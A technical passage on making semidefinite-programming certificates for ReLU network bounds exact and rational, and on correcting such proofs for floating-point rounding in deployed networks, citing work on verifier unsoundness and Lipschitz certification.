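### How far the multipliers can move

Write Z = Z₀ + Σ pᵢZᵢ, where the pᵢ are the multipliers and the Zᵢ are fixed matrices that depend only on the network and the input box. If rounding changes each pᵢ by at most δ, it changes Z by a matrix of norm at most δ Σ‖Zᵢ‖, and no eigenvalue moves further than that. So if the smallest eigenvalue of Z is at least μ > 0, the rounded multipliers still give a PSD matrix whenever

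    δ ≤ μ / Σ‖Zᵢ‖.

For the neuron on [−1, 1], the matrix that multiplies γ has norm 1 and the one that multiplies λ has norm (1 + √2)/2, so the sum is about 2.21. At d = 1.001 the smallest eigenvalue can be about 0.00033, which allows errors of up to 0.00015. Rounding to four decimal places causes errors of at most 0.00005, so four places suffice. The multipliers that maximize the determinant of Z are γ ≈ 0.500999 and λ ≈ 1.001998. They round to 0.5010 and 1.0020, and the proof becomes

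    1.001 − y = 0.501(x − y)² + 0.501(y − 500/501)² + 1/1002
                + 0.501(1 − x²) + 1.002·y(x − y).

The condition is stricter than necessary. With λ = 1, any γ between about 0.485 and 0.516 proves the same claim, so two decimal places would have been enough. Near the best bound, the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue is close to (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to running the network at x = 1. Both constraints hold with equality at that vector, so changing their multipliers does not change ξᵀZξ there. A small rounding error in the multipliers therefore lowers the smallest eigenvalue only in proportion to the square of the error.

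Larger networks need only a few more digits. The earlier example with two inputs and 400 neurons has 1,202 multipliers without the repeated nonlinearities. If each coefficient matrix has norm 1.2 and the solver leaves a margin of μ = 10⁻⁵, errors of up to 7×10⁻⁹ in each multiplier are safe, so eight decimal places are enough.

In practice, one can round coarsely, run the exact check, and retry with more digits if the check fails, without working out the condition. John Harrison introduced this loop in 2007 for proving polynomial inequalities. leanprover's *sos*, a 2026 implementation for the proof assistant Lean, tries every denominator from 1 to 31 and then powers of two up to 2⁶⁶.

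Rounding can even correct a false answer. In *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017), Okudono, Nishida and colleagues wanted a polynomial that is nonnegative wherever y ≤ −1 and negative inside the unit disk. The solver's polynomial failed the first condition, because it was −0.00004 at (0, −1), where the two regions almost touch. After rounding the ratios between its coefficients to simple fractions, their tool obtained 34y² − 68y − 102. This equals 34(y + 1)(y − 3), which is exactly zero at y = −1 and has the right sign on both regions.

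### Exact elimination accepts singular matrices

The exact test for whether a matrix is PSD is LDLᵀ factorization in rational arithmetic, with one extra rule for zeros. At each stage, the test examines the diagonal of the remaining matrix.

1. If a diagonal entry is negative, reject.
2. If a diagonal entry is zero but its row has a nonzero entry, reject. A 2 × 2 block with diagonal entries 0 and b and off-diagonal entry a has determinant −a², so it has a negative eigenvalue.
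3. Otherwise pick a positive diagonal entry p with column v, subtract vvᵀ/p, and continue.
4. If no positive diagonal entry is left, the remaining matrix is zero. Accept.

Each subtraction removes one square from ξᵀZξ, so an accepted matrix comes with an explicit sum of squares.

For the neuron at d = 1, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 1, the pivots are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the exact test accepts the certificate. No floating-point test that allows for rounding error can accept it. For the false claim that passed MOSEK's test, with d = 1 − 10⁻⁸, the last pivot is −10⁻⁸, so the exact test rejects it.

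However, only one pair of multipliers works at d = 1, so the exact test also rejects γ = 0.50000001. Rounding to seven decimal places recovers γ = 1/2. This works because the exact certificate consists of simple fractions. A trained network with irregular weights is unlikely to have such a certificate.

Determinants give another exact test. A symmetric matrix is PSD if and only if all its principal minors, the determinants of submatrices that use the same rows and columns, are nonnegative. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) uses this test in disproving a conjecture of De Klerk and Laurent. For the neuron at d = 1, the seven minors are 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, and 0. An n × n matrix has 2^n − 1 principal minors, so the test is practical only for small blocks. Checking only the n top left minors is not enough for singular matrices. For example,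 the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and −1 has top left minors 0 and 0 but is not PSD.

### The length of the numbers

Exact elimination has no rounding error, but the numbers it produces can get long. The k-th pivot is the determinant of the leading k × k block divided by that of the leading (k − 1) × (k − 1) block. A k × k determinant is a sum of products of k entries, so it can have about k times as many digits as a single entry. If the entries are b-bit integers over a common denominator, Hadamard's inequality limits the determinant's numerator to about k(b + ½ log₂ k) bits.

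Suppose that each entry of Z has 60 binary digits, roughly what the product of an eight-decimal multiplier and a single-precision weight requires. For the matrix with 403 rows, the longest numbers can reach about 7,800 decimal digits, and the elimination takes some 20 million steps, which a computer could finish in minutes. For 10,000 neurons, the longest numbers can reach about 200,000 digits, and the elimination takes about 3×10¹¹ steps. At a millisecond per step, it would take about ten years on one processor core. Martin-Dorel and Roux call exact rational checking "simple but costly", and ValidSDP's floating-point test overtook an exact tool on larger problems.

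But a rational proof doesn't require exact elimination. In *On Exact Polya and Putinar's Representations*, Magron and Safey El Din (2018) compute an approximate factor and then account for the error exactly. Their idea applies to DeepSDP as follows.

1. Subtract a small ε from the diagonal of Z and compute a Cholesky factor R̃ in floating point.
2. Treat the entries of R̃ as exact fractions and compute E = Z − R̃ᵀR̃ without rounding. E is close to εI.
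3. Check that every diagonal entry of E is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

If the check succeeds, Z is PSD, because an off-diagonal entry e of E in row i and column j contributes

    2e·ξᵢξⱼ = |e|(ξᵢ ± ξⱼ)² − |e|(ξᵢ² + ξⱼ²),

with the sign of e in the square. The diagonal covers the negative part, and everything left is a sum of squares.

Magron and Safey El Din prove that for polynomials in general, the output length and running time grow polynomially with the degree and exponentially with the number of variables. That guarantee is useless for a quadratic form in thousands of variables, but counting digits directly gives a much better bound. If the entries of R̃ are at most 1 and the user rounds them to 60 binary places, no number in step 2 needs more than about 140 binary digits at 10,000 rows, and the same 3×10¹¹ steps take hours.

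However, Z again needs a margin. The error bound for Cholesky factorization requires ε to be about n²u when the diagonal entries are near 1, or 10⁻⁸ for 10,000 rows. This is the size of the constant c in Rump's test. So for large networks the exact approach can no longer accept singular matrices and needs about as much back-off as the floating-point test, but the reader can check the proof without knowing the error theorem.

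### Why sum-of-squares certificates need a projection

Much of the literature on exact certificates concerns sums of squares, where rounding is harder. In the earlier example, p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ equals zᵀQz with z = (x², y², xy) only if q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1. Suppose a solver returns q₁₂ = −1.83 and q₃₃ = 2.66, and we round both to one decimal place. Then q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ becomes 2.7 − 3.6 = −0.9, so zᵀQz no longer equals p.

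Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, repair this by projecting the rounded matrix onto the set of matrices that satisfy the equations. Here three entries of Q contribute to the coefficient of x²y², namely q₃₃ and the two copies of q₁₂. The sum is too large by 1/10, so each entry gives up 1/30. The result is q₁₂ = −11/6 and q₃₃ = 8/3, which satisfies the equation exactly, and Q is still positive definite. For general equations Az = b with independent rows, the projection of a rounded vector z₀ is

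    z = z₀ + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(b − Az₀),

which is rational whenever A, b and z₀ are.

The projection could push Q out of the PSD matrices, so it needs a margin. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's Q, δ its distance from the set of exact solutions and τ the rounding error, both measured as the root of the sum of squared entries. The projected matrix differs from Q by two perpendicular parts, one of length δ and one of length at most τ. By Pythagoras, it is PSD if

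    τ² + δ² ≤ μ².

Using more digits reduces τ, but δ can be reduced only with a more accurate solver. Kaltofen, Li, Yang and Zhi extended the method to quotients of polynomials and, as Okudono and colleagues note, combined it with Gauss–Newton iteration. The iteration refines the numerical solution, which reduces δ before rounding.

DeepSDP does not need the projection because its certificate is a list of free parameters. Peyrl and Parrilo call this the image representation. Sums of squares can be written this way too, with q₁₂ = s and q₃₃ = −1 − 2s, so that only s is rounded. For polynomials of high degree this takes too many parameters, and using the equations is more efficient. In DeepSDP the parameters are more efficient, because only 1,202 multipliers determine the 81,406 separate entries of the symmetric matrix with 403 rows.

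### Problems with only irrational solutions

Some SDPs have rational data but no rational solution. The conditions

    ⎡ 2  x ⎤            ⎡ 2x  2 ⎤
    ⎣ x  1 ⎦ PSD   and  ⎣ 2   x ⎦ PSD

require x² ≤ 2 and x ≥ √2, so x = √2 is the only solution. A solver returns 1.41421356, and no amount of rounding turns this into a certificate.

Irrational numbers can also come up in verification. If the inputs lie in the unit disk, the largest value of x₁ + x₂ is √2, and the multiplier that proves it is √2/2. The user can avoid irrational numbers by claiming a slightly weaker bound. The multiplier 5/7 proves x₁ + x₂ ≤ 99/70, which is 0.00007 above √2, and the pivots of the slack matrix are 5/7, 5/7 and 0.

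Every DeepSDP problem with a box of inputs also has a rational certificate for any d above the best provable bound. Mixing certificates as described earlier gives a positive definite Z, so nearby multipliers also prove d, and some of those are rational. Irrational numbers may be necessary only for proving the best bound itself.

Writing down the optimal solution of a semidefinite program (SDP) exactly is usually hopeless. Peyrl and Parrilo cite a calculation for a generic SDP with a 20 × 20 matrix and 105 constraints, in which each number in the optimal solution is a root of a polynomial of degree about 1.67×10⁴¹. Numerical solvers can approximate the same solution quickly.

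A tight relaxation is an exception. In that case, Z maps the network's run ξ at a worst-case input to zero, and if that input is a corner of the box, exact arithmetic gives ξ as a vector of fractions. Requiring Zξ = 0 adds linear equations for the multipliers. For the neuron, ξ = (1, 1, 1) gives γ = λ/2, λ = 1 and d = γ + 1/2, which determine the whole certificate without a solver. In larger networks, the equations would fix some multipliers, and the others could still be rounded. Provers for polynomial inequalities already use this idea, called facial reduction. *IneqAgent* (2026) works in reduced coordinates when the zero directions of a matrix are known exactly, and leanprover's tactic estimates them from the solver's output and rounds them to fractions.

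If an SDP has no positive definite solution and the zero directions are unknown, a rational certificate may not exist. This matters more for the moment matrix than for the multipliers, since the network can force the moment matrix to be singular. In *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs*, Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata show how to prove that an exact, possibly irrational solution exists near an approximate one.

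The method replaces the inequality "X is positive semidefinite" with equations. Let X* be an exact solution of the highest possible rank, r, and let X̃ be a close approximation to X*.

1. Estimate r from X̃ and find r columns that are clearly independent. Suppose they come first.
2. Add the equation X·(Y; I) = 0, where Y is an unknown r × (n − r) matrix stacked on an identity matrix. This forces n − r eigenvalues of X to be exactly zero.
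3. Fix enough entries of X at their approximate values to leave an isolated solution.
4. Solve the polynomial equations exactly.

Near X*, the other r eigenvalues stay positive because eigenvalues change continuously. Every real solution close enough to X* is therefore PSD, although the equations contain no inequality. For the example above, the first matrix gives 2Y + x = 0 and xY + 1 = 0, so x² = 2. The certificate is the polynomial x² − 2 and an interval, such as 1.4 to 1.5, that contains only the positive root.

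The last step limits the method to tiny problems. In one example in the paper, with a 3 × 3 matrix, the exact solver returned five points, of which three were real and one gave a PSD matrix. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata tested 20 degenerate problems from the literature, each in its original form and after a random change of coordinates. The method certified 16 in both forms, in at most about eight seconds each. The other four had matrices with only four to six rows, and most of their runs reached the ten-minute limit. For DeepSDP, claiming a slightly weaker bound is far easier than using this method.

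### Rational certificates for ReLU networks

Linear programming has none of these difficulties, and exact certificates for neural networks have started there. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that a verifier should export a rational certificate for each step of its argument, so that nobody needs to trust the solver. Suppose that the relaxed network satisfies the linear inequalities Av ≤ b. A certificate for the claim cᵀv ≤ τ is a vector q with

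    q ≥ 0,   qᵀA = cᵀ,   qᵀb ≤ τ.

The proof is cᵀv = qᵀAv ≤ qᵀb ≤ τ. A similar vector with qᵀA = 0 and qᵀb < 0 proves that the inequalities have no common solution, which lets a verifier discard part of the input range.

In Gokavarapu's main example, two inputs between 0 and 1 feed the neurons zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − 3/4), and the claim is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2. The relaxation gives zᵢ ≤ xᵢ/4, and the certificate is (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1), with a multiplier of 1/4 for each bound xᵢ ≤ 1 and 1 for each neuron's bound. All the examples are about this size, so the paper establishes the format but doesn't show how well it scales.

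If a linear program with rational data has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible set. Solving a rational linear system gives that corner, so exact multipliers exist even for the best bound, without any back-off. A certificate of contradiction needs at most one more nonzero multiplier than there are variables. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a certificate grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions.

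An SDP counterpart would contain the weights, the input box, the bound d and the multipliers, all as fractions. If the relaxation uses presolve bounds on the neurons, each bound needs its own proof, which could be a linear certificate like Gokavarapu's. The checker would check the signs of the multipliers, build Z from the weights and show that Z is PSD. For a dense matrix, the time for that last step grows at least as fast as the cube of the matrix size, even with short numbers, whereas the linear check needs one pass over the data. The extra work would often be worthwhile, because DeepSDP's bounds were much tighter than the linear relaxation's on random five-layer networks.

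### Checkers in Lean

Proof assistants can already check rational PSD certificates for other problems. *Lean-PEP* (Guo and Ang, 2026) comes closest to what DeepSDP would need. It proves worst-case bounds for optimization algorithms. Like DeepSDP's, its certificate consists of nonnegative multipliers for known quadratic inequalities and a PSD matrix for what remains. Its main example bounds how far the objective value can be above the minimum after two steps of the proximal gradient method.

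Unlike DeepSDP, this problem has equations, nine in 21 unknowns, because the values of the unknown functions must cancel. Guo and Ang's program rounds some of the unknowns to fractions with a common denominator near 500,000, solves the equations exactly for the rest and then computes the matrix. Exact elimination writes the eight-row matrix as a sum of six squares, so the matrix is singular and would fail a floating-point test. The certified bound is 62500/499999, which exceeds the best possible value of 1/8 by 2.5×10⁻⁷.

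Guo and Ang ran the solver with eight different settings, and in five of the runs it reported an inaccurate solution. The runs gave seven distinct outputs, and all seven led to proofs that Lean accepted. This is good evidence that a solver's reported status matters little when an exact check follows. The checks took 46 to 68 seconds each, which is long for a matrix with eight rows, but Lean also had to check that the certificate belonged to the right problem.

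Guo and Ang show why a certificate must also be compared with the intended problem. When they replaced one of the assumptions with the claim itself, the certificate's arithmetic was still correct, and only this comparison exposed the forgery. A DeepSDP certificate that supplied its own matrix would have the same weakness, since a PSD matrix proves nothing about a network unless the checker has derived it from that network's weights.

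Other recent proofs give Lean the finished squares, so it only has to multiply them out. For *A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4* (2026), Lean checks that the rational weights are nonnegative and that the weighted squares add up to the right polynomial. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) also combines explicit certificates with a formal proof written by a team of AI agents. DeepSDP could use the same design, with the approximate factor R̃ as part of the certificate.

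For neural networks, *TorchLean* (2026) provides a Lean checker that converts the certificate's numbers to a fixed floating-point grid, then recomputes linear bounds node by node. The components of an exact DeepSDP checker therefore exist, but nobody appears to have combined them. The main obstacle is size. Guo and Ang's matrix has eight rows, while the matrix in even a small DeepSDP problem has hundreds.

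## Whether a proof about real arithmetic covers the deployed network

Every certificate discussed so far, including the exact ones, concerns the function that the network's formula defines over the real numbers. The program that runs in a vehicle or on a server computes a slightly different function because it rounds after almost every operation. Even a correct rational certificate therefore doesn't by itself prove that the deployed program is safe.

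Even a single neuron can exceed a bound proved in real arithmetic when it runs in single precision. Let y = ReLU(x + b) with x between −1 and 1 and b = 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, which single precision can store exactly. The true maximum is 1 + b, and the multipliers γ = 1/2 and λ = 1/(1 + b) give an exact proof that y ≤ 1 + b. But single precision has no number between 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³, so at x = 1 the processor rounds the sum up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The deployed neuron's output therefore exceeds the proven bound by 2⁻²⁵, about 3×10⁻⁸.

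In larger networks, the result also depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software libraries use an order that suits the processor, and on parallel hardware the order can change between runs, so the same weights can define many slightly different functions.

### Verified networks that fail when they run

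Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether these differences can make a verifier's claim false. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver and is meant to settle every case exactly. They ran the networks with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. For each implementation, they looked for an image that MIPVerify declared robust and a second image, within the permitted distance, that the network classified differently.

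Jia and Rinard found such pairs in 82 of 320 cases. The count ranged from 8 of 64 for matrix multiplication on a GPU to 32 of 64 for the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately. They searched for images where robustness held with almost no margin, so the images were not typical.

Looser verifiers have some protection against floating-point error. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the versions with almost no margin. DeepSDP's bounds are usually loose too, so it should have similar protection. The protection disappears if an attacker chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard constructed a network that CROWN wrongly declared robust, and they found counterexamples on all five implementations.

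They also reject two simple remedies. One is to verify a network for input changes of up to 0.1 but claim robustness only up to 0.09999. This guarantees nothing without a proof that the margin exceeds the numerical error. The other is to use an exact solver. Its results apply only to networks that also run in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that supports this.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

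Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) name the two kinds of guarantee in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network in real arithmetic, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as deployed, with a particular number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary, one input has several possible outputs, and all of them must be safe.

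Many theoretically sound verifiers use interval arithmetic to account for their own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough for practical soundness. An interval computed in one order always contains the exact sum, but it can miss the result that the deployed program gets by adding the same numbers in another order. Using the order that gives the most extreme result would solve the problem, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

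One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly, on networks designed to behave differently in different environments. One such network classified 98.11 percent of MNIST test images correctly in one environment and 0.11 percent in another. In some cases, changing the number of images processed at once was enough to change a network's behavior.

All ten configurations failed on the network that reacts to precision and on the hardest of three networks that react to the order of operations. All ten handled the easiest of those three correctly. None of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the hardest network's bad behaviour, so the verifiers' failure there concerns possible but unobserved runs. The experiments included no SDP verifier, but DeepSDP's proof also covers only the network in real arithmetic, so it is not practically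 sound either.

### Lipschitz certificates with a correction for rounding

Attackers built these networks, so they don't show how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures this for another kind of certificate. Let m(x) be the margin between the network's highest score and a competing class's score. If this margin changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs, and m(x) > Lε, then the competing class cannot win within distance ε of x. Murray, Tobler and Syeda had earlier built a certifier that performs this check in exact rational arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness.

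L usually overestimates how fast the margin changes, but this did not leave enough room for rounding errors. On each of three networks, Murray collected 30 false certificates in single precision, at distances between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. In half precision, the distances were between about 4×10⁻⁴ and 9×10⁻³.

At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image. When Murray changed the weights to amplify rounding errors, the same search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for the MNIST network, 2.5 percent of those for Fashion MNIST, and 7.9 percent of those for CIFAR-10. The changed networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier could not distinguish them from the originals.

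Increasing L cannot fix this. Rounding can make the outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by a fixed step, so no finite L holds for the deployed network at every distance. Murray therefore keeps the L of the real network and bounds the rounding separately. The error model is the usual one, with a relative error of at most u per operation, plus a tiny constant a for results too close to zero for a relative error bound. The analysis proceeds layer by layer. It first checks that no number can overflow and then bounds how far the computed activations can be from the real ones, for every input within ε and every order of summation. With m̂(x) for the computed margin, the corrected condition is

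    m̂(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ covers the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ covers it at any other input within ε of x. The condition needs both because L applies only to the network in real arithmetic. The proof therefore has to go from the computed margin at x to the exact one, and then from the exact margin at the other input back to the computed one.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and the certifier could certify, in single precision:

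| Task | No correction | Worst-case correction | Correction with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The last column also uses a double-precision run of the network to measure the size of the activations and rounding errors near an input. Even without these measurements, the correction lowers the results by at most 3.6 percentage points on five of the six tasks.

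CIFAR-10 is the exception. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the uncorrected condition depends on ε, and the ratio of that length to ε is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the 62 characters. Network size does not explain the exception, since both networks have the same architecture.

A verifier's certified accuracy also depends on where it accounts for rounding. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, adds a rounding term to every product in its analysis, while Murray's method subtracts one total at the end. Murray compared the two on five image networks, with settings that undercounted GPUPoly's rounding errors. GPUPoly kept 99.6 percent of its certified accuracy on MNIST but only between 1.3 and 70 percent on the others. Murray's method kept between 76.6 and 99.9 percent. An SDP certificate can also subtract one total for rounding at the end.

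### The matching correction for an SDP certificate

The correction needs a bound on the rounding error of a sum that holds for any order of the operations. Jeannerod and Rump (2013), in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic*, proved that if a processor rounds to nearest and no result overflows or underflows, the computed value of an inner product wᵀx with n terms differs from the exact one by at most

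    n · u · |w|ᵀ|x|,

where |·| takes the absolute value of each entry. This avoids the search for the worst order that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. In return, the bound is usually much larger than the actual error.

Let x̂ᵏ be the computed activations that enter a layer with n inputs, weights W and biases b. Suppose that every entry of x̂ᵏ is within eᵏ of the true activation, and that presolve bounds limit the true activations to aᵏ in absolute value. Both eᵏ and aᵏ are vectors that hold for every input in the set X. The network's inputs are already floating-point numbers, so e⁰ = 0. Each layer then has three effects:

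1. Errors in the incoming activations change Wx + b by at most |W|eᵏ.
2. Computing the layer adds an error of at most (n + 1)u(|W||x̂ᵏ| + |b|), counting the bias as one more term. No entry of |x̂ᵏ| exceeds that of aᵏ + eᵏ.
3. ReLU involves no rounding and never increases the difference between two numbers.

Together these give

    eᵏ⁺¹ = |W|eᵏ + (n + 1)u(|W|(aᵏ + eᵏ) + |b|).

The output layer follows the same formula without the ReLU. If e is the resulting error bound for the outputs, the claim cᵀf(x) ≤ d needs a correction of ρ = |c|ᵀe. Including the repair for a slightly negative eigenvalue, the computed outputs f̂ satisfy

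    cᵀf̂(x) ≤ d + τB² + ρ   for every input x in X.

The deployed network is safe if the threshold is at least as large as the right side. Murray's condition includes the correction twice. It appears only once here because the SDP bounds the real-arithmetic outputs over the whole input set and doesn't use a computed margin. For the neuron at the start of this section, ρ is about 1.2×10⁻⁷, four times the actual excess.

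### One layer in single precision

Take a layer with 100 inputs between 0 and 1, weights of ±0.1 and biases of ±0.1. The absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to at most 100 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 10.1. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6×10⁻⁸, so the rounding error of each neuron is at most

    101 × 6.0×10⁻⁸ × 10.1 ≈ 6.1×10⁻⁵.

Suppose the earlier network, with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, uses such layers, and the presolve bounds limit every activation to 1. In the formula, each layer can multiply incoming errors by 10, the sum of the absolute weights in a row. The correction for one output is then ρ ≈ 0.068.

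Most of this growth is unrealistic because it would require the errors to match the signs of the weights in every layer. Murray instead measures the error vector by its Euclidean length. A 100 × 100 matrix with random entries of ±0.1 typically stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 2, and using this factor reduces ρ to 0.0043.

The same calculation for other number formats gives:

| Arithmetic | Rounding error of one layer, per neuron | Correction ρ at the output |
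|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1×10⁻¹³ | 8×10⁻¹² |
| Single precision | 6.1×10⁻⁵ | 0.0043 |
| Half precision, with sums in single | 5.5×10⁻⁴ | 0.05 |
| Half precision throughout | 0.5 | 51 |

When all arithmetic is in half precision, the correction is useless, since the true output cannot exceed 10.1. This agrees with Murray's experiments, in which the certifier certified no inputs in half precision and lost none to rounding in double precision. But programs rarely do all their arithmetic in half precision. As El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, networks commonly store weights and activations in low precision but add up the products in high precision. This reduces the correction by a factor of about 1,000 (third row). The certificate must then use the low-precision weights.

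In single precision, the network's rounding can matter far more than the certificate's. If the smallest eigenvalue of Z is −10⁻⁸, the repair adds 4×10⁻⁶ to the bound, about a thousandth of ρ. Replacing this certificate with an exact one would barely improve the guarantee for the deployed network. In double precision, the repair is far larger than the network's rounding error.

The correction can be smaller if we know the order in which the program adds numbers. Lange and Rump show in *Sharp estimates for perturbation errors in summations* that if the program adds numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, the height of this tree of additions can replace the number of terms. For 101 terms, the factor falls from 101 to 8. *TAO* (2025) also describes a probabilistic model that treats rounding errors as independent and zero on average. Under this model, the total error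 typically grows with the square root of the number of terms. But the resulting bound holds only with high probability, and an attacker can choose numbers for which the errors are not independent.

### Applying the certificate to the computed values

Another way to bound the effect of rounding uses the SDP's multipliers. The algebraic identity behind the safety proof holds for any numbers x and y, so it also applies to the computed activations. Let ŷⱼ = ReLU(v̂ⱼ) be neuron j's computed output, where v̂ⱼ is its computed incoming value. Let vⱼ be the exact result of applying the weights and bias to the same computed activations, and suppose that |v̂ⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ δⱼ.

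The ReLU constraints hold exactly for v̂ⱼ, so they can fail for vⱼ only by a small amount:

    λⱼŷⱼ(vⱼ − ŷⱼ) ≥ −|λⱼ|ŷⱼδⱼ
    νⱼ(ŷⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ −νⱼδⱼ

If Z is PSD and the certificate uses no repeated nonlinearities, the identity gives

    cᵀf̂(x) ≤ d + Σ (|λⱼ|ŷⱼ + νⱼ)δⱼ + (rounding error of the output layer).

Each neuron's rounding error now enters once, weighted by its own multipliers, and need not be followed through later layers. In the example with 400 neurons, this correction is smaller than 0.0043 if |λⱼ| + νⱼ averages less than about 0.23 over the last three hidden layers. If Z has a slightly negative eigenvalue, the repair term τB² is still needed, and B² must cover the computed activations as well.

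### Whether this is a separate error

A defender of ordinary certificates can reply that the certificate is still a valid proof about the network in real arithmetic, and that rounding in deployment is a separate error to add at the end.

The formula d + τB² + ρ supports this reply. Z does not depend on how the deployed program rounds, so one certificate can serve several number formats, each with its own ρ, as long as the weights are the same. If ρ is too large in half precision, the guarantee for single precision still holds. Murray's results suggest that for ordinarily trained networks in single precision, ρ is often small enough to keep most certificates valid. But someone has to compute ρ before the certificate guarantees anything about the deployed network.

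The reply is weaker when the weights come from an untrusted source. Murray's altered weights increased rounding errors by a factor of about a million without changing the Lipschitz constants, so the certificate did not reveal the problem. The error was still additive, but far too large to ignore. The corrected check detected it and certified nothing on those networks at the usual distances.

The software must also do the arithmetic that the error bound assumes. Jeannerod and Rump's bound covers ordinary sums in any order, including sums computed in blocks, but not Winograd's or Strassen's faster methods for multiplying matrices. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero in single and double precision and offers no supported way to turn this off. In the bound, this replacement only changes the tiny constant a and adds similar terms for additions. If the program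 rounds in one fixed direction, the bound needs 2u in place of u. If the software merges layers or converts the weights to another format, it runs a different network, which needs its own certificate or a bound on how much it differs from the original.

Activation functions other than ReLU can add their own errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in real arithmetic but sometimes does in single precision. DeepSDP's constraints for repeated nonlinearities rely on the activation never decreasing. A certificate that uses these constraints for SoftSign would still be valid for the network in real arithmetic, but the argument from computed values would need another correction. If the property to prove is that an output never decreases, there is no margin from which to subtract ρ.

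An alternative is to verify the floating-point program directly, which avoids the gap but so far works only for small networks. According to Murray, the study's benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and existing program verifiers solve few of its problems.

Another option is to change the deployed network so that floating-point error cannot affect its sums. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of one number s₀ and weights to multiples of another, s₁. Every exact sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible floating-point error in a sum, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, regardless of the order of addition or the hardware. The network must still round its activations to multiples of s₀ between layers, and an SDP certificate would have to account for that step. This rounding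 would be the same on every machine, so a single proof could cover them all.

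## How often neural network problems are too close to singular

Rump's test and most of the exact checks need Z to be positive definite by some margin. Their defenders expect a small back-off to provide that margin. The main evidence against them is that SDP relaxations of deep networks tend to lose strict feasibility, meaning they no longer have a solution whose matrix is positive definite. But strict feasibility can fail on either side of an SDP, and only the side with Z contains the proof. The consequences differ greatly depending on whether Z is singular only at the best bound, Z is singular whatever the multipliers, or the moment matrix G is singular whatever its entries.

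### Z singular only at the best bound

Let d* be the best bound that DeepSDP can prove, and let G* be a moment matrix with that value. At d = d* + t, weak duality gives Z • G* ≤ t. If no eigenvalue of Z lies below μ, then Z • G* is at least μ times the trace of G*, so

    μ ≤ t / tr(G*).

For the neuron on [−1, 1], the trace is 3, which gives the earlier limit of t/3. For the matrix with 403 rows and activations around 1, a back-off of 0.001 can raise the smallest eigenvalue to at most 2.5×10⁻⁶. Rump's constant for that size is 1.8×10⁻¹¹, so the margin could be 100,000 times what the check requires.

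Mixing certificates, as described earlier, gives a lower bound on the margin. If the weaker certificate proves d* + T with a smallest eigenvalue of m > 0, giving it a weight of t/T in the mix proves d* + t with a smallest eigenvalue of at least about mt/T. The margin therefore grows at least in proportion to the back-off t, but this argument doesn't determine how small m/T becomes in a deep network.

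### Z singular whatever the multipliers

Back-off cannot help if a variable has no quadratic term. In DeepSDP without the repeated nonlinearities, the diagonal entry of Z for neuron j is λⱼ, because only the constraint yⱼ(vⱼ − yⱼ) = 0 contains yⱼ². Suppose a verifier knows that a neuron is always active and replaces its ReLU constraints with the equation y = v, with one multiplier ν. The neuron's diagonal entry is then zero, and the zero rule of exact elimination requires every other entry in its row to be exactly zero.

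Take y = x with x between 1 and 2, and the claim y ≤ d. The quadratic function belonging to Z is

    γx² + (ν − 3γ)x − (1 + ν)y + d + 2γ.

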